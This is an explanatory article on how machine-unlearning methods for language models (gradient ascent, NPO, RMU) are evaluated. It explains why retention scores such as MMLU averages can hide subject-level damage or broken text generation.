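# Measuring what a language model keeps after machine unlearning, and what the measures miss

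## What unlearning does and why a second score goes with it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer knows, or no longer produces, some chosen material. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the practice to privacy regulation and the wish to remove individual training examples from systems already in use. Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

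A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. After enough text, the weights hold grammar, facts, skills and a few passages word for word, all mixed together, so there is no separate entry for a given person or book that an engineer could delete.

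Developers still have several reasons to remove material from a model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions leaked personal data, copyrighted books that a model can recite, help with biological weapons, and the European and Californian privacy laws that require companies to delete a person's data on request.

A language model stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so an edit aimed at one subject can damage others. A model with enough damage will pass any test that only checks whether it fails to give the forbidden answers. Alongside the forgetting score, researchers therefore publish a retention score, which is any number they offer as evidence that the unlearned model kept its other abilities. This is very often accuracy on MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

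### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The strict definition starts from the training data. Let D be everything the developer trained on. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence has to go, and the retain set R is the rest. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure whose result follows the same probability distribution as a model trained from the start on R alone. (Training involves random choices, so the same data can yield slightly different models, and the definition compares distributions for that reason.) Approximate unlearning allows a tolerance τ:

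$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the model trained on R (the retrained reference), the script L stands for the distribution of each, and Dist is some measure of distance, taken over either the weights or the models' answers. An evaluation has two halves, questions about F and all other questions. In both, the unlearned model should behave like Θ_R, which never saw F.

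Retraining on R meets the definition by construction, but almost nobody can afford it for a large model. An older scheme, SISA, splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the affected sub-models. Lizzo and Heck point out that SISA needs a special training pipeline and a lot of storage, and that it can't be applied to a model that a company has already trained in the ordinary way. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that outsiders often have no access to the training data. So most studies of language models adjust the existing weights and judge the result without a retrained model for comparison.

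The "retain set" is defined as all the remaining training data, but in practice the term can mean a small sample of text that the unlearning procedure trains on to keep the model's other behavior stable, or a list of questions for scoring the finished model. Some papers use both. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026), for example, uses 100 question-answer pairs for training and another 100 for scoring. Anyone who reads a retention figure needs to know which data was used for training and which for scoring, because a high score on text the model has just trained on is weak evidence about what else it has kept.

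### Removing data and removing a capability

Many projects called unlearning aim to make a model unable to do something, such as help with a cyberattack, no matter which training documents the knowledge came from. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is a different problem from unlearning particular documents and should have a different name.

In their main example, a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now unlearn them. The model could stop answering the exact problems in that collection and still solve hard mathematics of the same kind, because the solutions helped to build a general skill. It should keep that skill only if the retrained reference, a model trained without the solutions, would also have it. High retention is therefore not good in itself, since the unlearned model may have kept a skill that the reference would lack.

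Capability removal has no such reference. Somebody has to draw a boundary, for instance between instructions for a bomb and ordinary chemistry, and the natural standard for everything on the permitted side is the model before unlearning. A retention score therefore measures how close the unlearned model is to the original on permitted material, and its usefulness depends on how well the test questions cover that material.

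*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar distinction between removing the influence of training data and suppressing outputs, and warns that conflating the two causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. Specialists also disagree about which methods do which. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class gradient ascent, the simplest method, as an attempt at removal because it runs training in reverse, while Yoon and colleagues class it as suppression because it acts on the probability of particular outputs. The literature still uses "unlearning" for both aims.

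So do the main test beds:

- **Who's Harry Potter**, which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich introduced in 2023, uses 300 questions about the novels to measure forgetting and standard public benchmarks to measure retention.
- **TOFU**, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 20 question-answer pairs on each of 200 invented authors, and the task is to make a model trained on all of them forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors.
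- **WMDP**, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, contains 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and lower accuracy counts as better forgetting.
- **MUSE** scores a model on six criteria, among them word-for-word memorisation, privacy leakage and preserved usefulness, with the Harry Potter books as one of its targets.
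- **RWKU** targets real knowledge about 200 celebrities, probes for it with adversarial prompts as well as plain questions, and measures retention on five general abilities.

According to Yoon and colleagues, TOFU and MUSE provide a retrained reference model, while RWKU and WMDP do not. TOFU can provide one because its authors are fictitious, so they were not in any model's earlier training data. A short extra training run that leaves out the forgotten authors therefore produces the reference.

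### The loss, and three ways to fill it in

Methods that change the weights mostly share one recipe. They minimise a loss, a number that training pushes down, made of two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(D_f;\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(D_r;\theta)$$

θ stands for the weights, D_f for the forget set, D_r for the retain set in its training role, and λ for the weight on retention. With λ at zero the optimiser has no reason to preserve anything. With λ very large the safest course is to leave the model almost unchanged. Ren and colleagues describe two usual choices for the retain term. One is the ordinary prediction loss on retain text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original model's, which is zero when the two agree exactly.

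**Gradient ascent** takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and reverses its sign:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. Minimising this lowers the probability of the forgotten answers. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. As the probability approaches zero the loss heads for minus infinity, and the updates keep their size even for an example that the model has already lost. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. In their run on 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, the model's score on other material soon fell to zero and its text turned to gibberish.

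**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO), their remedy, puts a floor under the loss:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

π_ref is the original model and β a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight,

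$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the model being trained is identical to the original, so W is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Once the probability of an answer has dropped far below its original value, W is close to zero and that example contributes almost nothing to the update. In a simplified setting (logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples), Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. W slows the damage, but a retain term is still needed to specify what to preserve.

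**Representation Misdirection for Unlearning** (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations, the intermediate numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token. Its forget term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless target:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\, \frac{1}{L_f} \sum_{t \in x_f} \big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\rVert_2^2$$

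Its retain term ties the activations on harmless text to their old values:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\, \frac{1}{L_r} \sum_{t \in x_r} \big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \big\rVert_2^2$$

M_updated(t) and M_frozen(t) are the activations for token t at one chosen layer, in the model being changed and in an untouched copy. L_f and L_r are the numbers of tokens in the passages, **u** is a fixed random unit vector, and c sets the target's distance along **u**. The full loss adds the retain term with a weight α, which corresponds to λ. For Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, Li and colleagues chose the seventh layer, c = 6.5 and α = 1200. Their experiments suggest that oversized activations in an early layer make the text hard for later layers to process.

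The retain term starts at zero because the two copies begin identical, and it grows only as the forget term changes activations on harmless text. D_r alone determines what counts as harmless. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers and computing texts for this role, but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, a general corpus far from the hazardous subjects, because closely related text tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. Wikitext, however, gives RMU little information about the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology.

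### What a forgetting score misses

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has, in a sense, forgotten perfectly. Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain why every unlearning method also needs a test of usefulness. Such a model is a degenerate solution, meaning that it scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

Zhong and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, with and without retain data in training, and scored each resulting model on the biology part of WMDP and on MMLU.

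| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio accuracy (lower means more forgetting) | MMLU accuracy (higher means more retention) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.70% | 58.12% |
| RMU without retain data | 25.84% | 25.50% |
| RMU with retain data | 31.89% | 57.18% |
| Gradient ascent without retain data | 24.65% | 25.25% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | 62.77% | 57.29% |

Questions on both tests have four options, so blind guessing earns about 25 per cent. On WMDP-Bio alone, gradient ascent without retain data looks best. RMU without retain data comes next, scoring about six points lower than RMU with retain data. But both models trained without retain data score at chance on MMLU, a broad test on which the original model got 58 per cent right. They may have lost what they knew about every subject, or only the ability to pick the right letter, and we cannot tell which from these two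 scores. Their low WMDP-Bio scores are therefore not evidence of selective forgetting.

With retain data in training, RMU lost less than one point on MMLU and stayed about seven points above chance on the hazardous questions. That result looks solid, since Li and colleagues had earlier reported 57.1 per cent on MMLU and 31.2 per cent on the hazardous questions for the same model. They used Wikitext for the retain term and a slightly different prompt format. Virology scores fell steeply, however, which the MMLU average doesn't show.

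The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. Gradient ascent with a KL term barely lowered the model's MMLU score, but it also removed almost none of the knowledge it was meant to remove. On retention alone, this model would score well, and the untouched model would score even better.

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained reference can reveal some of the damage unlearning does, but not all of it. TOFU's forgetting score, "forget quality", compares how strongly the two models favour true answers over false ones on the forget set, and reports the p-value of a statistical test for a difference. A badly damaged model does not resemble the reference, so its score drops too. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the authors in TOFU by gradient ascent, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. They also found, in a run with NPO, that raising the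 weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and retention, but raising it further to 5 made forget quality worse. Because the comparison uses only questions from the forget set, it can still miss damage elsewhere.

Paired testing is now the norm. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public online collection and found that 82 per cent evaluated their methods with both forget and retain questions. They caution that the curators of such a collection may favour certain kinds of work. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 per cent of the papers, so much of what the field knows about retention depends on how these two benchmarks test it.

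Even with two scores, researchers must still decide how to combine them. Zhong and colleagues also ran a Harry Potter test on Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, and ranked the methods by adding the drops in the forgetting scores to the changes in the retention scores. One version of gradient ascent, trained on question-answer pairs without a retain term, came third in their main comparison of twelve methods and settings, with a total of +38.62, even though its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 61.46 to 36.45 per cent. It had forgotten everything about the novels, which raised its total by enough to outweigh that loss.

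The same experiment included two retention scores: MMLU and a measure of how closely the model's answers to 100 general questions matched the wording of reference answers. The two could change by very different amounts. When the model was trained on question-answer pairs using NPO with a KL term, its MMLU score fell by less than a point, to 60.55 per cent, while its score on the 100 questions fell from 84.29 to 26.38.

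## Measuring general ability with MMLU and similar benchmarks

MMLU is a general benchmark, meaning a fixed public test of broad ability that was not designed with unlearning in mind. How it is built and scored determines which kinds of damage can show up when a model's scores before and after unlearning are compared.

### How MMLU works

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how much a model had learned from its training text across many fields. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, one of them correct. The researchers set aside five questions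 per subject as worked examples and 1,540 questions overall for tuning. The rest form the test, which has at least 100 questions in each subject. Hendrycks and colleagues count 14,079 test questions, while *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) counts 14,042, a difference too small to affect any calculation here.

To score a model, the evaluator builds a prompt from a line that names the subject, up to five solved examples, the question with its options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the scoring program looks at only four of them:

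$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt and p_θ is the model's next-token probability. The letter with the highest log-probability counts as the model's answer, and accuracy is the share of questions where that letter is correct. The model doesn't generate any text; Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free text is hard to grade and has no standard metric.

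MMLU's rules leave the prompt fairly open, and *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* points out that this makes scores from different papers hard to compare. GPT-3, the largest model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, scored 43.9 per cent with worked examples in the prompt and about 37.7 per cent without them. This six-point gap, between two scores for the same weights, is larger than many of the losses that unlearning papers report.

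Researchers use a shared program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, to fix the prompt and the scoring rule. Li and colleagues ran both WMDP and MMLU on it, with no worked examples, which was possible because the two tests share a format. This convenience partly explains why MMLU became standard in this field, as does its breadth. Ren and colleagues define the utility of an unlearned model as its ability to answer accurately any input outside the forget set. Nobody can test every such input, but MMLU's 57 subjects provide a ready-made sample that is easy to run.

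### RMU's results by subject

In 2024, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models. They reported overall MMLU accuracy and separate scores for four subjects, two close to biosecurity and two close to cybersecurity. The question counts per subject in this table come from *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), and the scores are percentages.

| MMLU subject | Test questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
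|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 14,042 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 144 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 166 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

When Li and colleagues announced an earlier version of the method, they said it left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched". The top row supports that claim, but the virology row does not, since Zephyr and Yi scored at about the level of guessing. All three models also lost at least 20 points in computer security.

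Some of the virology loss may be intended, because Li and colleagues class expert-level virology as knowledge to remove. But they also conclude from the virology scores that RMU "unlearns too much", since it removed introductory virology as well. They class general computer security, such as what ransomware is, as knowledge to keep, so the fall in computer security looks unintended.

Later studies still run MMLU before and after unlearning, but they use the scores differently. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) computes MMLU with the same harness and uses it only to detect damage. A drop counts as damage, and a score at or above the original model's counts as no damage on this measure. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures general ability with the MMLU subjects not used in its other question sets, and draws 40 questions at random from each set to save computing time. A retention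 table with a single MMLU column can't reveal a pattern like RMU's because it shows only the average.

### How an average hides a ruined subject

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's virology accuracy by 30 points and changes nothing else. Virology supplies 166 of the 14,042 questions, so the pooled average, in which every question counts equally, falls by

$$30 \times \frac{166}{14{,}042} \approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

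A benchmark score also has a sampling error, because the questions are only some of those that somebody could have asked. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 58 per cent accuracy on the whole test, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points. Losing most of its virology knowledge would lower a model's overall score by less than that.

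Large subjects affect the average more. Professional law has 1,534 questions, about 11 per cent of the test, so a fall of just over three points there would lower the average as much as a 30-point fall in virology. Averaging the 57 subject scores with equal weight gives virology a little more influence, but a 30-point fall there would still lower the average by only about half a point.

Zephyr's real results show the same thing. Its scores before and after RMU correspond to a fall from 87 to 43 correct answers in virology and from 65 to 45 in computer security, a combined loss of 64. The one-point fall on the whole test amounts to about 140 fewer correct answers. So if the published average is pooled over all questions, two subjects with less than 2 per cent of the questions produced nearly half of the net loss.

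The obvious remedy is to report each subject separately, but the samples are then small. For a subject with 166 questions and 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 3.9 points and the 95 per cent interval is about plus or minus 7.6 points. At the same accuracy, the interval is plus or minus 9.8 points with 100 questions and about 15.5 with 40, the number drawn in TRIAGE.

If we treat each before and after score as a separate sample, Zephyr's 26.5-point fall in virology is far outside the margin of error for a difference, which is about 10 points. The 20-point fall in computer security also exceeds its margin of about 13.5 points. The 4.9-point fall in college biology comes from seven questions out of 144 and is less than half the margin of 11 points. The college computer science score changed by one question. Li and colleagues read these last two results as evidence that RMU preserves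 general biology and computer science, but the results are also consistent with a moderate loss in either subject.

Virology is also an awkward measure because wrong answer keys are especially common in this subject, as *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found. A well-informed model loses points on such questions, so its score has less room to fall when unlearning removes what it knew. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues ran for comparison, scored 93.9 per cent in college biology but 58.2 per cent in virology, and wrong keys probably account for part of that gap.

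Even the guessing level is not exactly 25 per cent within a subject, because some letters are correct more often than others. *When Benchmarks are Targets* reports how often each letter is correct in each subject. In virology, B is correct for 53 of the 166 questions and D for 32, so a broken model that always answered B would score 31.9 per cent, and one that always answered D would score 19.3 per cent. In college chemistry, D is correct for 41 of the 100 questions, so a model that always answered D would appear to still know some chemistry.

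### Comparing the two models question by question

Treating the scores as separate samples wastes information. The original and the unlearned model answer the same questions, and on most of them they will usually give the same answer. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong contribute to the difference. Let b be the number that the original gets right and the unlearned model gets wrong, and c the number that go the other way. The fall in accuracy and its standard error are then

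$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

After unlearning, Zephyr answered about 140 fewer questions correctly on the full test. Li and colleagues did not publish how many answers changed in each direction, so suppose that 490 went from right to wrong and 350 from wrong to right. The standard error of the loss is then 0.21 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would raise the standard error to 0.59 points, and the interval would include zero.

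Pairing helps even more when the damage is narrow. If a model lost 50 virology questions and no other answers changed, the pooled score would fall by only 0.36 points, but that fall would be about seven times its paired standard error. The evaluator would know that something had broken and could locate it with a breakdown by subject. In practice, unlearning also flips some answers elsewhere, and with 840 of these other flips, the same fall would be less than two standard errors. This is a good reason to do the paired comparison within subjects too.

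Seven fewer correct answers in college biology can be strong or weak evidence of a real loss, depending on how many answers changed. If the unlearned model got seven questions wrong that the original had right, and gained none, all seven changes would go in the same direction by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If it lost 27 and gained 20, the net loss would still be seven, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The published percentages are the same in both cases, but an evaluator can tell them apart by keeping the per-question answers, which the test already produces.

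Paired comparisons seem to be rare in this literature. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, on questions about TOFU's invented authors. They drew 2,000 random resamples of the matched questions and recomputed the difference each time (a paired bootstrap). For one method on Llama-3.1-8B, the retention score rose by 0.3 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.6. Their 3,800 questions were enough to measure a change of less than a point.

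### What four letters leave out

Even a more precise MMLU score only measures how well a model chooses between letters. The scoring program compares the probabilities of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose an unlearned model puts 99.9 per cent of its probability on a meaningless string and divides the remaining 0.1 per cent among the four letters. The program marks the answer correct if the right letter has the largest share, even though a person who typed the same question into a chat window would get the meaningless string.

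In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On one example question, models unlearned with NPO and with RMU both switched from the correct answer, B, to D. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a fragment of text and the RMU model produced an incoherent sentence. NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters to similar values, well below those of the tokens in the malformed text. RMU had mostly changed the order of the letters' scores and left the overall profile closer to the original. One example can't establish how often this occurs, so Fan and colleagues also ran tests in which the model has to write.

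The clearest comparison is on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The NPO and RMU versions had forgotten the hazardous material to a similar degree, with WMDP accuracy of 36 and 32 per cent. Their MMLU scores were also close, at 72 and 76 per cent, as were their scores on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, at 51 and 53 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems for which the model writes out its solution, the NPO model scored zero and the RMU model scored 90 per cent. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the NPO model scored 14 per cent and the RMU model scored 45 per cent.

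MMLU can show the difference between the same two methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO scored 46 per cent and RMU scored 60. The Qwen experiment shows that two models can have nearly the same MMLU score even when one of them can no longer do school arithmetic in writing. It doesn't settle which method is better in general, because Fan and colleagues ran it as a check on a second architecture, with one method from each of two families.

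Using MMLU alone can also make a good method look worse than it is. In the Llama experiments, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a refusal over the answer it is meant to forget, scored no better on MMLU than the NPO family. Its main advantage was that its GSM8K and IFEval scores stayed comparable to the original model's, which a study that measured retention only with MMLU would have missed.

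*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that taking the best of four options in MMLU favours models that no longer produce fluent text. The paper reports MMLU scores mainly for comparison with earlier work and advises against using them to measure usefulness.

Adding more multiple-choice tests doesn't fix this. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) runs MMLU together with ARC (school science), SIQA (social common sense), RACE (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common falsehoods). That adds several kinds of reasoning, but these are largely tests in which the model picks from a list. Tests that require writing cover different ground:

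- GSM8K needs several correct steps in a row and a correct final number. A model whose text falls apart, or which has lost its arithmetic, will fail. It covers almost no factual knowledge.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required format. A model can follow them and still write falsehoods.
- TriviaQA asks for a fact and offers no options, so the model has to produce the name or date itself. Answers are short, and the score depends on the overlap between the model's words and an accepted answer.

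*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses MMLU to test knowledge outside the forget set, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA for reliability, TriviaQA for answering questions without listed options, and AlpacaEval for the quality of longer writing. GSM8K, IFEval and TriviaQA would not show whether a page-long explanation is accurate or whether a conversation stays coherent. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr scored 51.2 per cent on MMLU after unlearning with an older method called SCRUB, but its score on MT-Bench, a graded conversation test, fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

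A benchmark also stops being an independent check once a model has trained on its material. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods, and one of them, NPO+IRM, trains on GSM8K problems during unlearning to make the result more stable. GSM8K is also one of their two written-answer retention scores. For NPO+IRM, a good GSM8K score is therefore weak evidence about other written reasoning, and IFEval is the better guide.

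### Tool use, a skill that benchmarks usually leave out

Many developers now deploy language models as agents, which can search the web, call other programs and keep a memory between sessions. None of the benchmarks above tests whether a model can still do these things after unlearning. Lin and colleagues built AUBench to study unlearning in agents, and list authorised tool use among the abilities that unlearning should preserve.

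AUBench uses TOFU's invented authors and questions. Each author has pages in a small offline copy of the web, 800 pages in all, and a search tool always returns the same results for the same query. A separate memory program, Mem0, can add stored records to the prompt. Lin and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the authors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: gradient ascent with an ordinary prediction loss on retain text (GD), gradient ascent with a KL retain term (KL), and NPO. The 3,800 questions about the other authors were the retain set for scoring, and GD and KL also trained on examples about those authors.

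The score is token-level F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\lvert T_{\text{pred}} \cap T_{\text{ref}} \rvert}{\lvert T_{\text{pred}} \rvert + \lvert T_{\text{ref}} \rvert}$$

T_pred and T_ref are the words in the model's answer and in the reference, including repeats. The results on retained authors, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model and method | F1, no tools | F1 with search | Questions on which it searched | Empty answers with search |
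|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 50.2 | not run | not run | not run |
| Llama, GD | 48.7 | 24.8 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama, KL | 50.4 | 24.8 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama, NPO | 34.4 | 15.2 | 48.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, original | 43.4 | not run | not run | not run |
| Qwen, GD | 32.0 | 5.3 | 80.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen, KL | 19.1 | 18.7 | 57.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen, NPO | 24.7 | 15.1 | 76.4 | 25.2 |

Without tools, GD and KL seem to have left Llama almost intact. With a search tool that covers the authors in question, the same two models scored about half as well. All six unlearned models scored lower with the tool, and their average fell from 34.9 to 17.3. Lin and colleagues suggest that the Llama models fail to use the search results because the results conflict with the altered weights. Much of the loss on Qwen has a simpler explanation, since the GD model returned nothing for more than half of the questions.

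Lin and colleagues never ran the original models with the search tool, so it isn't clear that unlearning caused all of this. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on short answers about invented authors may handle search badly even before unlearning. Word overlap also penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference or are much longer.

Comparisons between the unlearned models are safer. All three Llama versions started from the same model and had the same tool, so any difference in how often they searched must come from the unlearning. The GD and KL versions searched on about 97 per cent of the questions, and the NPO version on 48.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues found this difference only because they counted tool calls as well as scoring answers.

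When given memory as well as search, Qwen after unlearning with KL rose to an F1 of 63.0 on the retained authors, but it searched on only 0.1 per cent of the questions. The stored records apparently supplied the answers, so the high score does not show that it could still use the search tool. AUBench currently has no separate success rate for authorised tasks, such as finding a public page and acting on it. Its closest measures of tool use are F1 with search and the rates of tool calls and empty answers.

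### Why general benchmarks are still worth running, and what to report

Despite these faults, MMLU is good at detecting collapse. TRIAGE classes 13 of its unlearned models as globally destructive, and all of them lost substantial general accuracy. Eleven fell to the level of guessing. The other two, both versions of Llama-3.2-3B after gradient-ascent methods, fell by 14 points, from 54.5 to about 40 per cent. A few dozen questions per subject are enough to detect losses this large, without refined statistics.

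The test also takes little compute. Each question needs one pass through the model to read four probabilities, with no long text to generate and no second model to judge the answers. A researcher can run the test on the model from every training setting and discard the ruined models before spending money on better tests. Because many papers report scores on the test, researchers can also compare a new method's score with older ones, provided that the prompt and the scoring rule match.

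*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) adds MMLU to the MUSE benchmark and reports an accuracy of 0.000 after gradient ascent, 0.21 with a retain term, and 0.19 and 0.26 for two versions of its own method. MMLU is usually scored by taking the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability. Under that rule, a model that always preferred one letter would still get roughly a quarter of the questions right, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the scoring relied on text the model wrote. The best result, 0.26, is about what guessing would score under the usual rule. Whether it reflects preserved ability depends on the original model's accuracy when scored the same way.

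A low MMLU score after unlearning is good evidence of damage. A stable score rules out collapse and large losses spread over many subjects, but the model may still have lost most of its knowledge of one subject or its ability to write. Fan and colleagues note that tests that adapt to the model can expose gaps in knowledge that fixed tests miss.

Anyone who publishes a general benchmark as a retention score should give the reader the following:

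- The original model's score from the same run, with the harness version, the number of worked examples and the way the program reads the answer. For TOFU and MUSE, "original" needs a definition. Both first train the model on the material it will later forget, and Fan and colleagues found that this step alone lowers IFEval scores. The model just before unlearning is the right baseline for damage from unlearning, and the model before that extra training shows the total loss.
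- The number of questions, and whether the average weights questions or subjects equally.
- How many questions the unlearned model lost and how many it gained, with a paired interval. The two counts matter even when they cancel out.
- Separate scores and question counts for the subjects closest to the forget set, chosen before anyone looks at the results. With 57 subjects, about three would fall outside a 95 per cent interval by chance even if unlearning had changed nothing.
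- At least one test in which the model writes its own answer, with the share of empty or malformed outputs and a note on whether any of the test's material went into training.
- If the model will work as an agent, its results with tools, the rate at which it uses them, and the same figures for the original model.

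## Building and scoring a retain set

A general benchmark uses the same questions whatever a model has to forget, but a scored retain set can include questions close to the forget set, where damage is most likely. The score depends on where the examples come from, how close they are to the forget set, whether the model also trained on them during unlearning, and how a program marks the answers.

### Where the examples come from

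The most direct source of a retain set is the training data left after removing the forget set. TOFU can provide this because Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write all 4,000 question-answer pairs from assigned attributes such as an author's birthplace, birth year and genre. After the task removes 2, 10 or 20 authors, the retain set consists of the other 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 questions. These have the same form as the forgotten questions and differ only in the people they ask about. Ren and colleagues call such a retain set idealised, because developers often don't know in advance what a user will want removed and so can't prepare a matching set. A filter on names can also solve the TOFU task, because the prompt told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question.

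In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built two retain sets from real text. For the first, they randomly divided recent BBC news articles into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set. For the second, they used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain set. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers from excerpts. The boundary between the sets is less clear in the second task because the encyclopedia repeats facts from the novels. For example, one retain question is about the spell that opens things.

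The developer of a deployed model may no longer have the training data, or may not be allowed to use it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) therefore approximates the retain set with text close to the forget set, such as harmless academic papers for WMDP, and general text, such as WikiText. Training does not directly protect knowledge that neither kind of text covers.

Evaluators can also write new questions about real facts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* for their test, SUITE, which covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster and Steve Jobs's medical history. Before any unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered only 51 per cent of the Challenger retain questions correctly. Questions the model already got wrong can't show a loss, so only about half of this set could detect damage.

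### How close the examples lie to the forget set

TOFU scores three groups of questions at increasing distance from the forgotten authors: questions about invented authors the model should remember, about real authors, and about world facts. In one experiment, Maini and colleagues removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B using gradient ascent with an ordinary prediction loss on retain examples. They measured ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Recall fell sharply on retained authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts, so testing only world facts would have made the unlearning look almost harmless.

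Closeness also matters for the retain examples used in the training loss. Ren and colleagues cite a finding by Hwan Chang and Hwanhee Lee that a model loses less of its other abilities during unlearning when the retain examples have the same sentence structure as the forget examples. Their explanation is that gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in a forgotten text, including harmless phrases such as "who is the author of". If the retain examples contain the same phrases, the retain term can raise their probability again.

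This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experience that RMU worked better with Wikitext than with biology papers. But a question can share wording with the forget set and be about a different subject, so the two results may concern different kinds of closeness to it. SUITE separates these kinds with 16 tiers of questions at increasing distance in subject, a group that copies the form of the forget questions (such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres), and a group that reuses their words in another sense (such as what the depth is of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed).

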